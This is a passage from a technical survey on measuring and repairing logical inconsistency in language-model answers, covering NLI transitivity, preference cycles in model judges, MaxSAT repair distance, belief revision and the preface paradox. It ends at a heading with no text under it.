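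Chaining soft rules is safer if, once we know B, learning A tells us nothing more about C. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) proves that support then carries along the chain but weakens at each step. For example, if A raises the probability of B by 0.7 and B raises the probability of C by 0.8, A raises the probability of C by 0.56. The penguin example fails this condition because learning that a bird is a penguin tells us a lot about whether it flies. A tester with data on penguins would do better to count how many of them fly than to use the chain. Without such data, it is safest to apply transitive closure only to the hard rules.

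### Transitivity in models from 2019

In the examples so far, the tester supplied the links in the chain. Li and colleagues tested NLI models, whose own labels are the links. The labels a model gives to pairs among three related sentences constrain each other. If "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", and the second sentence contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", then the first must contradict the third.

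They took 100,000 triples of image captions (P, H and Z) and ran BERT on the pairs P–H, H–Z and P–Z. BERT broke at least one of four transitivity rules in 4.5% of triples, and in 14.8% of the triples where a rule applied. They then trained BERT further, with penalties for breaking the symmetry and transitivity rules. The table shows τ for each rule before and after this training. The "chance" columns, calculated from the paper's label counts, show what τ would be if the P–Z label were drawn at random from the labels the model gave to P–Z pairs.

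| Labels for P–H and H–Z | Required label for P–Z | τ before | Chance | τ after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment, entailment | entailment | 16.0% | 79% | 15.1% | 88% |
| entailment, contradiction | contradiction | 49.6% | 81% | 46.5% | 95% |
| neither, entailment | not contradiction | 9.0% | 19% | 1.8% | 5% |
| neither, contradiction | not entailment | 9.3% | 21% | 4.8% | 12% |

The share of all triples that broke the second rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but τ barely moved. The share fell mostly because the model's labels met the rule's conditions less often, in about 3,600 triples before the training and about 430 after it. The share of P–Z pairs that the model labeled "neither" rose from about 60% to 84%. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since real pairs of sentences are mostly unrelated, and accuracy on the standard tests held steady. The model did improve relative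 to chance, but by much less than the drop from 1.8% to 0.2% suggests.

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, applied the idea to question answering. They built symmetric pairs by replacing a word with its opposite, which flips the right answer. Their transitive examples join two questions. For example, if a tsunami makes wood wetter, and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami should increase weathering. On WIQA, a dataset of cause-and-effect questions, the language model RoBERTa broke the symmetric rule in 13.9% of examples and the transitive rule in 10.0%. Training on the added questions, with a penalty for inconsistency, cut these rates to 8.3% and 2.5%. Training on ordinary paraphrases instead left the overall violation rate at about 12%, so extra data alone didn't produce the gain.

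Their method assumes that causes always chain, which isn't true. Eating salt makes people drink more, and drinking more makes them less thirsty, but eating salt doesn't make them less thirsty.

### Cycles in preferences

Rankings avoid the penguin problem. If A is better than B and B is better than C by a single standard, then A is better than C, with no exceptions. Researchers test whether language models follow this rule when they judge which of two texts is better. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three.

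Suppose that a judge compares five summaries, A to E, in all ten pairs. It always prefers the earlier letter, except that it prefers E to A. A and B win three comparisons each, C wins two, and D and E win one each. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the classical formula for the number of cyclic triples:

cyclic triples = all triples − the sum, over all items, of wins × (wins − 1) ÷ 2

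The sum counts the triples without a cycle, because each of these has exactly one item that beats the other two. Here the formula gives 10 − (3 + 3 + 1) = 3, and the cyclic triples are ABE, ACE and ADE. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest possible number of them. That maximum is 5 for five items, so here ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A judge that picks winners at random makes about a quarter of all triples cyclic.

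Reversing the judge's verdict on E and A removes all three cycles. The smallest set of comparisons whose reversal removes every cycle is called the minimum feedback arc set, and here it contains one comparison. The number of cyclic triples is like a violation count, because one odd comparison can produce many of them, while the size of the minimum feedback arc set is a repair distance for rankings. The minimum feedback arc set is much harder to compute. *Feedback Arc Sets and Feedback Arc Set Decompositions* (2025) cites the result that finding it is NP-hard even when the judge has compared every pair, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

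Counting cyclic triples can miss cycles when some comparisons are missing. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and nobody asks about A and C or about B and D, there is a cycle of four but no cyclic triple. Asking about A and C would create a cyclic triple whichever the judge preferred.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, avoid this problem by sampling groups of items and recording the share of groups with no cycle of any length. They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on judging summaries, ranking documents by relevance and putting events in order. With groups of five, between 68% and 97% were free of cycles, depending on the model and the task. A judge that flipped coins would manage about 12%, since only 120 of the 1,024 ways to decide ten comparisons match a ranking. (The paper gives a smaller total, which is a slip.)

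Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their comparisons less consistent. The share of cycle-free groups fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and stayed the same in the other. For Deepseek-chat-v2 on summaries, it fell from 93.1% to 79.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to apply a different standard to each comparison.

A judge can have few cycles and still be poor. On summaries, Mistral-7B had no cycle in 95% of groups, but it gave the same verdict only 60% of the time when the two summaries swapped places. A judge that always chose the first option would have no cycles if the tester always listed the items in the same order. Liu and colleagues also trained two versions of a model, one on preference data with 10% of the labels flipped and the other on the same data with the labels replaced by comparisons from a single estimated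 ranking. The share of cycle-free groups was 91.9% for the first version and 95.4% for the second, while agreement with human judges stayed at about 70%.

### Model judges in 2026

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models from 2024 and 2025 compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that the average hides problems in particular documents. Some of the gap arises because eight summaries form 56 triples, which gives each document many chances to contain a cycle. If cycles occurred independently in 0.8% of triples, about 36% of documents would have one, close to the 33% observed for the judge with that rate. For the judge with 4.1%, independence predicts about 90%, but only half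 of its documents had a cycle, so its cycles were concentrated in certain documents. In its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, which is more than coin flips would produce on average.

Gupta and Kumar also computed exact feedback arc sets and ranked the eight summarizing systems after removing the cycles. Compared with ranking by number of wins, agreement with human rankings rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. Each change came from one pair of systems trading places, so the test was too small to show whether removing cycles helps.

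*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude triples treated as untestable, such as those where one answer wins both of its comparisons, so they are not comparable with rates calculated over all triples.

Pokharel and colleagues asked whether a judge with few cycles also gives the same ranking when run again. A judge that picked a random order each time would have no cycles, but its rankings would change from run to run. They had three small open models prioritize people for housing and patients for emergency care. Llama had the highest ζ on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs on all four, even though its ζ was the lowest on three.

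The wording of the question also affects consistency. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked for preferences between numbers, between names and between fictional cities, using 50 versions of the same question. They estimated the feedback arc set as a share of all comparisons. For numbers, it was 0.2% when the question was which number the model "would put first" and about a third when it was which number the model "personally" fancied. Some of this inconsistency comes from presentation order. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that favored whichever item came first would contradict itself even without any longer cycle. After a majority vote over all 50 versions, 17% of comparisons for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names would still have to be reversed to remove every cycle.

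*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports evidence against the usual assumption that cycles come from a judge with one underlying ranking making random slips. Seven open-weight models made the same comparisons many times. Under that assumption, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this pattern more often than chance allows, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed.

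Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices mix several rankings, each free of cycles. If a model follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three. Statistical models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than those with one. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking. The choices in those 8 had failed the test for one ranking with random slips, so a mixture of rankings doesn't explain their cycles either.

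## How many answers must change to restore consistency?

For yes/no answers, the counterpart of the minimum feedback arc set is the repair distance, the smallest number of answers that must change for the answers and rules to all hold together. If the swallow rules are hard, the swallow answers have a repair distance of 1, because changing "a swallow is a fish" to no removes every violation. The repair cost weights each change, usually by the model's confidence in the answer. For the swallow answers, it is 0.6.

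With only a few statements, a program can find the repair distance by trying every combination of true and false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a puzzle with eight true/false statements and 16 rules, and defines both a count of broken rules and the distance to the nearest combination that breaks none. Of the 256 possible combinations, 20 obey every rule. One combination in the paper breaks two rules. Making the fourth statement false or the eighth true would fix both, so a single change might be enough, unless it broke one of the other 14 rules. Larger sets have too many combinations to try, so they need a better method.

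### Turning answers and rules into clauses

Kassner and colleagues search with a weighted MaxSAT solver, which chooses truth values that minimize the total weight of broken clauses. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a statement or its negation. A clause is broken only if all its literals are false.

Each answer becomes a clause with one literal, weighted by the model's confidence. If the model answers yes to "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9, the clause is "bird" with weight 0.9. If it answers no to "a swallow has gills" with confidence 0.7, the clause is "not gills" with weight 0.7. Changing an answer breaks its clause and adds a penalty equal to the clause's weight.

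Each implication becomes a clause with two literals. "If it is a bird, it has wings" fails in only one case, when the swallow is a bird without wings, so it is equivalent to "not bird, or wings". The swallow example then consists of nine clauses:

| Clause | Where it comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| bird | answer | 0.9 |
| fish | answer | 0.6 |
| not gills | answer | 0.7 |
| wings | answer | 0.95 |
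| not bird, or wings | rule | 0.8 |
| not fish, or gills | rule | 0.8 |
| not gills, or fish | rule | 0.8 |
| not bird, or not fish | rule | 1.0 |
| not fish, or not bird | rule | 1.0 |

The last two clauses are identical, so calling a swallow both a bird and a fish carries a penalty of 2.0. Longer rules give longer clauses. For example, "If it has a tail, it is a dog or a cat" becomes "not tail, or dog, or cat".

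Giving a hard rule any weight above the total weight of the soft clauses has the same effect as giving it an infinite weight, because breaking the rule then adds a larger penalty than breaking every soft clause. The weights of the four swallow answers add up to 3.15, so if all the rules were hard, the tester could give each rule a weight of 4.

### Solving the swallow example by hand

Changing the answer about wings would add a penalty of 0.95 without removing any inconsistency, so the best solution keeps it. That leaves eight combinations of the other three answers to compare.

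| Answers changed | Price of the changes | Weight of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| fish | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| gills | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| bird | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| fish and gills | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| bird and fish | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| bird and gills | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| bird, fish and gills | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

The repair with the lowest penalty, 0.6, changes only "fish". Two other repairs also break no rules. One makes the swallow a fish with gills that is not a bird, for a penalty of 1.6. The other makes it neither a bird nor a fish, for a penalty of 1.5, since no rule requires it to be either. Changing only "bird" resolves the conflict between bird and fish, but it still breaks a rule because the swallow would be a fish without gills.

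### What λ decides

The solver has to weigh changed answers against broken rules, but a confidence of 0.6 and a rule weight of 0.8 may not be on the same scale. Kassner and colleagues therefore multiply every confidence by a number λ (lambda), which they set using part of their data that they kept out of the experiments.

With λ included, the penalty for changing "fish" is 0.6λ, while the penalty for keeping all four answers is still 2.8. The solver changes the answer if 0.6λ is less than 2.8, so λ must be below about 4.67. Above that value, it keeps every answer and leaves the contradiction in place.

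λ sets how strong the evidence from the rules must be to override the model. As λ approaches zero, the solver minimizes the total weight of broken rules and uses the model's confidences only to break ties. At exactly zero, changing an answer adds no penalty, and answering no to everything scores as well as any other repair.

The threshold also depends on how the tester writes the rules. If the exclusion between birds and fish counted once instead of twice, the penalty for leaving the answers unchanged would be 1.8, and the solver would keep the contradiction for any λ above 3.

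The rule weights in *BeliefBank* also came from tuning. Kassner and colleagues tried a range of values on 1,072 facts about seven entities and kept those that gave the most accurate answers after repair. They used one weight for all forward implications and mutual exclusions, and another for backward implications. The weights therefore don't measure how many exceptions each rule has. A system tuned this way will also leave some contradictions in place if removing them would make its answers less accurate. Repair costs from two systems with different values of λ are not comparable.

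### Changing an answer or withdrawing it

A tester can also repair a set by withdrawing answers, which leaves the model with no position on those statements. If the rules are hard and every answer is yes or no, the minimum number of withdrawals that restores consistency equals the minimum number of reversals, even though withdrawing an answer looks like a smaller step than reversing it.

If reversing some answers makes the whole set consistent, withdrawing those same answers must also work, because removing statements from a consistent set can't create a conflict. The fewest withdrawals needed therefore can't exceed the fewest reversals needed.

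When a tester withdraws the fewest answers needed to restore consistency, some combination of truth values satisfies the rules and all the remaining answers. If that combination agreed with a withdrawn answer, the tester could have kept that answer and withdrawn fewer. The combination must therefore give every withdrawn answer the opposite value, so reversing those answers also restores consistency. Withdrawing answers works whenever reversing them does, so the fewest withdrawals and the fewest reversals are the same number.

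For the swallow, withdrawing the answer "fish" is enough to restore consistency. The answer "bird" remains, and since no bird is a fish, it already implies that the swallow is not a fish.

### Hitting every conflict

Minimal conflict sets give another way to see the repair distance. With hard rules, the swallow answers contain two of them:

- "bird: yes" and "fish: yes"
- "fish: yes" and "gills: no"

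A repair must remove at least one answer from each set, and "fish: yes" is in both. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove the general rule that withdrawing a group of answers restores consistency if and only if the group contains a member of every minimal conflict set. If the group contains no member of some minimal conflict set, that whole set remains and the answers are still inconsistent. Conversely, if the remaining answers were inconsistent, they would contain a minimal conflict set with no member in the group. Mathematicians call a group that meets this condition a hitting set, so the repair distance is the size of the smallest one.

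"Bird: yes" and "gills: no" also form a hitting set, and neither can be dropped from it, but it is twice as large as the smallest one. So a repair with no unnecessary changes is not always the smallest repair. But a repair with the fewest changes or the lowest total weight never contains an unnecessary change, as long as every change has a weight above zero. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) proves this for logic programs and uses the result to find a repair with the lowest total weight without listing every possible repair.

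He and colleagues built test sets of about 34 claims each from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On average, each test set contained 4.8 minimal conflict sets but needed only 4.0 deletions of claims to become consistent, because some conflicts shared a claim. In the test sets built from VitaminC, the conflicts never overlapped, so both averages were 4.05.

If a set of answers contains five conflicts that share no answers, any repair must change at least five answers. This lower limit may be less than the number of changes needed. Suppose a model calls a swallow a bird, a fish and a mammal. Each pair of these answers conflicts, but any two pairs share an answer, so the limit is 1, even though two of the three answers must change.

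### Why the smallest repair is hard to find

Finding the repair distance is NP-hard, like finding the minimum feedback arc set. The proof shows that a fast method for finding the repair distance would also solve vertex cover, which is already known to be NP-hard.

In the vertex cover problem, a town wants a camera at one or both ends of every street, using as few junctions as possible. We can turn this into a repair problem by making one statement for each junction, having the model answer yes to all of them, and adding a hard rule for each street that the statements at its two ends can't both be true. Every rule is then broken. Changing an answer to no repairs the rules for all the streets that meet at that junction, so a set of changes restores consistency exactly when cameras at those junctions would cover every street. The repair distance is therefore the smallest number of cameras needed.

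Suppose five streets connect five junctions in a ring. Each camera covers two streets, so two cameras cover at most four and the town needs three. The answer is obvious at this size, but a town with hundreds of junctions has too many combinations to try them all.

In this example, the model could easily be consistent by answering no to everything, but making as few changes as possible is difficult. When every rule links only two statements, as in the swallow example, checking whether a set of answers is satisfiable is quick, but the town example shows that finding the smallest repair can still be hard.

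A simple greedy method approximates the smallest repair by withdrawing the answer that appears in the most conflicts, removing those conflicts from the list, and repeating. He and colleagues use this method and cite the standard guarantee that, with m conflicts, the result is at most 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest repair, which is at most about 5.6 times for 100 conflicts. A tester who reports a repair distance should therefore say whether the solver proved it to be the smallest.

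### What solvers do in practice

Kassner and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose solver that accepts weighted clauses. Another widely used solver is RC2, which Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva describe in *RC2* as a "core-guided" MaxSAT solver. It finds the optimum by repeatedly calling an ordinary satisfiability solver, which can only determine whether a set of clauses can all be true at once. RC2 ranked first among exact solvers in both the weighted and unweighted categories at the 2018 and 2019 MaxSAT Evaluations, according to the documentation of PySAT, the Python toolkit that includes it.

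The method starts by checking whether all the clauses can hold at once. If they can't, the satisfiability solver returns a core, which is a group of soft clauses that can't all hold alongside the hard ones. Any solution must break at least one clause in the core, so the total weight of the clauses it breaks is at least the weight of the lightest clause in the core.

In the swallow example with hard rules, the satisfiability solver might return "bird" (0.9) and "fish" (0.6) as a core, so every solution must break clauses with a total weight of at least 0.6. The program records this 0.6 as a lower bound. It then subtracts 0.6 from both weights, which leaves "bird" at 0.3 and "fish" at 0, and adds a new soft clause, "bird or fish", with a weight of 0.6, to account for solutions that break both. On the next call, the solver finds that all the remaining clauses can hold if the swallow is a bird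 and not a fish. This solution breaks a total weight of 0.6, which matches the lower bound, so no better solution exists.

Each core adds new clauses, so the problem grows at every step and can become progressively harder for the satisfiability solver (Berg and Jarvisalo, 2017). Debian's *RC2 algorithm*, a script that runs the method on Z3, takes the heaviest clauses first and extracts several cores at a time.

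Anyone can check that a proposed repair breaks no hard rules by going through the rules one by one. Checking that no other repair changes fewer answers is much harder, because it means ruling out all the alternatives. *Certified Core-Guided MaxSAT Solving* describes how a solver can write a proof of its result that a separate program can check.

Such a proof covers only the clauses given to the solver. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the code that turns a user's constraints and preferences into a MaxSAT problem. If the model mistranslates a constraint, an exact solver will find the best solution to the mistranslated problem, which may not be the best solution to the user's problem.

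### RevisionCost

Salla and colleagues define RevisionCost as the average number of commitments that a minimal repair changes to restore satisfiability. A commitment is the logical content that a program extracts from an answer. If each answer held one commitment, RevisionCost would be the average repair distance.

The published values don't fit this reading. Correcting every wrong answer restores consistency, so the repair distance can't exceed the number of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025, answered 80% of questions correctly in sets of about five, so it made about one mistake per set, but its RevisionCost without any repair step was 1.9. Averaging over only the inconsistent sets could explain this figure, but not the 0.3 that Salla and colleagues report after repair, since every inconsistent set needs at least one change. One answer may often produce several commitments,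 or the repairs they counted may not have been minimal.

Their repair procedure also has a different aim from MaxSAT. It works through the questions in order, and whenever a new answer creates a contradiction, it retracts as few earlier answers as possible, breaking ties in favor of keeping the new answer unchanged.

Suppose a tester asks about the swallow in the order fish, gills, bird, wings. The model says that the swallow is a fish, and the procedure accepts this answer. It then changes "no gills" and "bird", because both contradict "fish". The procedure changes two answers and leaves the swallow classified as a fish, while MaxSAT would change only one answer. If the tester asks the bird question first, the procedure changes only "fish". The procedure ignores confidence, so an early mistake can overturn later answers that the model gave with higher confidence.

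*LogicVault*, a similar system, gives the minimal conflict set back to the language model, which then has to revise its answer.

### The coherence gap

*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* (ICLR 2026) describes a system that uses weighted MaxSAT to pick the satisfiable set of answers with the highest total preference score. The system attaches a certificate that lets others check that the chosen set satisfies the rules and, optionally, that no better set exists. The paper also proposes two measures, a minimal-change repair distance modeled on belief revision and a coherence gap, which is the amount of log-preference the system gives up to make the answers satisfiable.

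Suppose the preference score for an answer is the logarithm of the model's probability for it, and the swallow confidences are such probabilities. The model gives "fish: yes" a probability of 0.6, but the best consistent set contains "fish: no", which has a probability of 0.4. The coherence gap is ln 0.6 − ln 0.4, or about 0.41, so the model's preferred set is 1.5 times as probable as the best consistent one.

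The coherence gap therefore also measures how much must change to restore consistency, but it weights each changed answer by ln(c/(1 − c)) instead of by its confidence c.

| Confidence | Price as raw confidence | Price as log-preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

Raw confidence charges 0.5 for changing an answer on which the model is undecided, and only about twice as much for changing one that is almost certain. Suppose that a model gives these answers about whales:

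- A whale is a mammal: yes, 0.99.
- A whale is a fish: yes, 0.6.
- A whale has gills: yes, 0.6.

The hard rules are that no mammal is a fish and no mammal has gills. With raw penalties, giving up "mammal" adds 0.99 and giving up both "fish" and "gills" adds 1.2, so the solver outputs that a whale is not a mammal. With log penalties, giving up "mammal" adds 4.60 and giving up the other two adds 0.81 in total, so the solver keeps the right answer. Scaling the raw penalties by λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both totals by the same number.

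Log penalties make sense only if the confidences behave like probabilities. If the model were overconfident and gave both mistakes a confidence of 0.95, the total penalty for changing them would be 5.89, and the solver would again discard "mammal".

The same paper extends the method to probabilities over whole sets of answers. It replaces the model's distribution with the nearest one that gives inconsistent sets no probability. Nearness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the divergence runs from the new distribution to the old one, the new distribution is the old one with the inconsistent combinations removed and the rest scaled up to total 100%. For the swallow, if the four answers are independent, the consistent combinations have a total probability of about 29% before scaling. After scaling, the probability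 that the swallow is a bird is 84%, that it is a fish 6%, and that it is neither 10%.

### Dalal's distance

The idea of counting changes to individual statements comes from belief revision. Dalal (1988) required a revised body of knowledge to include the new information and keep as much of the old as possible. To measure how much is kept, he compared "worlds", each a complete assignment of true or false to every statement.

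The distance between two worlds is the number of statements on which they differ. The distance between a set of beliefs and a world is the distance from that world to the nearest world in which all the beliefs are true. When new information arrives, Dalal's method takes the worlds that fit it and keeps those nearest to the old beliefs. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that this method satisfies all eight conditions for rational revision in the tradition of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson.

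A full list of yes/no answers describes exactly one world. If the tester treats the hard rules as the new information, Dalal's distance equals the repair distance, the number of answers that must change to reach the nearest world that obeys the rules. In the nearest such world for the swallow, it is a bird, has wings, has no gills and is not a fish. The distance to that world is 1.

If some statements have no answer, several worlds fit the beliefs, and Dalal's method measures distance from the closest one. *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021) describes an alternative that measures from the farthest one. The two methods give the same result when the tester has an answer to every statement.

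Dalal's distance can also rank repairs differently from a count of withdrawn answers when one answer covers several statements. Suppose that a model says "Ann, Bob and Cal are all at home" and "Dee is at home", and the tester then learns that either Dee is out or Ann, Bob and Cal all are. Withdrawing either answer restores consistency, so both repairs count as one withdrawal. Dalal's method counts the people whose location changes, so it selects the world in which only Dee is out. *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information* (2012) describes both Dalal's approach and one that keeps as many sentences as possible.

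Dalal's method can be hard to compute even when the rules are simple. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) proves that deciding whether a given world is among the nearest ones remains as hard as in the general case even when every clause has at most two literals, at most one of them unnegated. All five swallow rules have this form. Problems at this level of difficulty need only a few calls to a solver for NP problems, though each call may be slow. With 350 answers, for example, nine calls are enough to find the distance, each checking whether at most k changes can restore consistency for a different value of k.

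### When several repairs are equally small

A set of answers has one repair distance but may have many smallest repairs. If four separate pairs of answers conflict, changing one answer in each pair gives 2⁴ = 16 repairs of size four. A solver usually returns just one of these, and different solvers may return different ones. He et al. compare each repair with whichever valid smallest repair it matches best, so that their scores don't depend on which one the solver returns.

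Confidence breaks most ties, but sometimes by a very small difference. If the model's confidence is 0.81 in one answer and 0.80 in a conflicting one, the solver will always discard the second. The gap in total weight between the best repair and the next best shows how firm the choice is. For the swallow, the gap is 0.9. To find it, the tester can add a clause that rules out the first solution and run the solver again.

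When worlds tie for nearest, Dalal's method instead keeps all of them, so the revised beliefs contain only what is true in every one. If a model calls Rex both a cat and a dog with equal confidence, the revised belief is that Rex is one or the other.

### Adjusting for the size of the set

With fixed hard rules, asking more questions can raise the repair distance but never lower it, so larger sets tend to have larger distances. Dividing by the number of answers adjusts for set size and gives 1/4 for the swallow, but unrelated questions dilute this ratio, as they dilute the unconditional violation rate. Adding 40 consistent answers about trees would lower the ratio to 1/44.

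Dividing by the largest possible distance avoids some of this problem. Under the swallow rules, any set of four answers can be made consistent with at most two changes, so the model's answers, which need one, are halfway to the worst case. Of the 16 possible sets of answers, five need no changes, nine need one and two need two. A model that answered at random would average 0.81 changes, slightly fewer than the model in the example needs. For larger sets, a tester can estimate this baseline by generating random sets of answers and averaging their repair distances.

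### The smallest repair and the true one

If the rules are true, correcting every wrong answer restores consistency, so the smallest repair can't change more answers than that. The repair distance is therefore a lower limit on the number of wrong answers, and a tester can compute it without knowing which answers are right. A distance of 20 means at least 20 mistakes. A distance of 0 is compatible with any number of mistakes, as in the earlier case where four false answers about the swallow satisfied all the rules.

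The smallest repair may also change correct answers and keep the mistakes. The model that calls a whale a mammal, a fish and an animal with gills has made two mistakes, but its repair distance is 1, because changing "mammal" to no removes both conflicts. The repaired answers are consistent, but all three are false. MaxSAT works well when a model's mistakes are scattered and its confidence is a good guide to which answers are wrong. When several mistakes support each other, the solver tends to keep them and change the correct answers that conflict with them.

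He and colleagues similarly warn that when claims come from different documents, an inconsistency may reflect a real disagreement between sources. Deleting the fewest claims then tends to remove the minority view, whether or not it is correct.

The repair distance is no longer a lower limit on the number of mistakes if a hard rule has exceptions. If the tester makes "if it is a bird, it flies" a hard rule, a model that correctly answers that a penguin is a bird and doesn't fly has a repair distance of 1 despite making no mistakes. The solver would restore consistency by changing one of the two correct answers to a wrong one.

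## Must a large set of uncertain answers be consistent?

Every repair in the last section treated a contradiction as a mistake. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a contradiction that seems reasonable. An author believes every claim in his new book. Readers found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one claim in the new book is false, and he says so in the preface. Each belief seems sensible on its own, but they can't all be true, because if every claim in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

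Makinson tentatively answered that "rational" can describe a single belief or a whole set of beliefs. In his example, each of the author's beliefs is rational, and the paradox arises only if we conclude from this that the whole set is rational too. He accepted that the set is not rational and that the author would have to change some of his beliefs to make it so, but he didn't say which ones.

The repair distance here is 1, however long the book is, because dropping the preface restores consistency. If the claims are logically independent, dropping any one of them also restores it, so the minimal conflict set is all of the book's claims plus the preface.

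### Ten answers at 0.9

Suppose a model answers yes to ten unrelated statements with an accurate confidence of 0.9 in each. The probability that all ten are true is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 0.35. If the tester asks whether at least one of the ten is false, the model should say yes with a confidence of about 0.65. The eleven yes answers cannot all be correct, even though the eleven confidences obey the laws of probability. A consistency score that converts confidences to yes or no answers will therefore penalize a model whose confidences are accurate.

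Making this set consistent lowers its expected accuracy. A MaxSAT solver that uses the confidences as weights reverses the weakest answer, which is that at least one statement is false. The new answer, that all ten statements are true, has only a 35% chance of being right, so the expected number of correct answers falls from 9.65 out of 11 (ten times 0.9, plus 0.65) to 9.35.

The same problem can arise with a single multiple-choice question. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 and the tester asks whether each one is true, the model should answer no each time. These answers violate the hard constraint that at least one option be true. This resembles the lottery paradox in philosophy, in which each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose but one of them will win.

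A tester can check whether uncertainty could explain a contradiction. If some statements can't all be true, then at least one is false whatever happens, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. Take the three contradictory statements about Rex the poodle. If a model holds each at 0.6, the doubts add up to 1.2, and the confidences are compatible. If it holds each at 0.7, the doubts add up to only 0.9, and the confidences themselves conflict. For the swallow, "bird" at 0.9 and "fish" at 0.6 leave a total doubt of 0.5, so uncertainty can't excuse that contradiction if the rule between them is hard. (A total of 1 or more doesn't prove that the confidences are compatible.)

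The same sum gives the smallest number of answers that can contradict each other when the confidences are in order.

| Confidence that counts as yes | Fewest answers in such a conflict |
|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 3 |
| above 0.9 | 11 |
| above 0.99 | 101 |

When just two yes answers conflict, the confidences must therefore be faulty. But a conflict among dozens of answers might come entirely from rounding, which is another reason to expect low pass rates on large sets.

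### Replies to the paradox

One common reply, which Easwaran (2015) describes in *Dr. Truthlove* before offering a different one, is that the author needs sensible degrees of confidence but doesn't need consistent beliefs. This reply relies on what philosophers call the Lockean thesis, that believing something is just being very confident of it, say above 0.99. With 100 claims in the book, the author can be that confident of each claim and equally confident that at least one of them is false, without breaking any law of probability. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, use the two paradoxes to work out how belief and confidence would have to be related if the Lockean thesis is true.

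Easwaran lists several objections. For example, it's unclear why the threshold for belief should be one number rather than another, and human minds probably don't hold infinitely precise probabilities. The objection about precision is weaker for a language model, which outputs exact numbers, though these may not behave like probabilities.

His own approach starts from yes/no beliefs. Each true belief earns R points, each false belief loses W points, and having no belief scores zero. A set of beliefs is coherent, in his stronger sense, if no other set would do at least as well in every situation and better in some. Believing both that a swallow is a bird and that it is a fish scores R − W at best. If W is larger than R, holding neither belief scores higher in every situation, so the pair is incoherent.

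The eleven answers can pass this test. A belief with probability p scores pR − (1 − p)W on average, which is positive when p is above W/(R + W). If a false belief loses as many points as a true one gains, the threshold is 0.5, and holding all eleven beliefs gives the highest expected score. No other set can then score at least as well in every possible case and better in some, because its expected score would be higher. If a false belief loses twice as many points, the threshold rises to 2/3, and the preface, at 0.65, is just below it. The model should then give the ten answers and decline the eleventh, which leaves a consistent set.

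Littlejohn (2024) argues in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?* that it can be rational to hold beliefs you know to be inconsistent. He considers a visitors' book in which each friend writes an interesting fact, and the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. He argues that it would be dogmatic to reject the last entry, arbitrary to believe only some of the others, and too skeptical to believe none. He names Ryan and Adler among those who disagree.

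He also discusses the view that believing something means treating it as your best guess. Suppose that Venus Williams has a 40% chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10%. The best answer to "Who will win?" is Venus, but the best answer to "Will Venus win?" is no. Defenders of this view see no inconsistency, because they hold that what a person believes depends on the question under discussion. A tester who asked a language model both questions would record a contradiction, so mixing open and yes/no questions in one batch can produce contradictions even when all the answers come from the same probabilities.

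Some philosophers treat consistency as an ideal only for what a person takes for granted while working something out. This seems right for some uses of language models. If a program takes all ten answers as premises, its conclusion may depend on all ten being true, which has only a 35% chance. If a reader looks up one answer at a time, the contradiction with the eleventh does little harm.

### Checking the confidences directly

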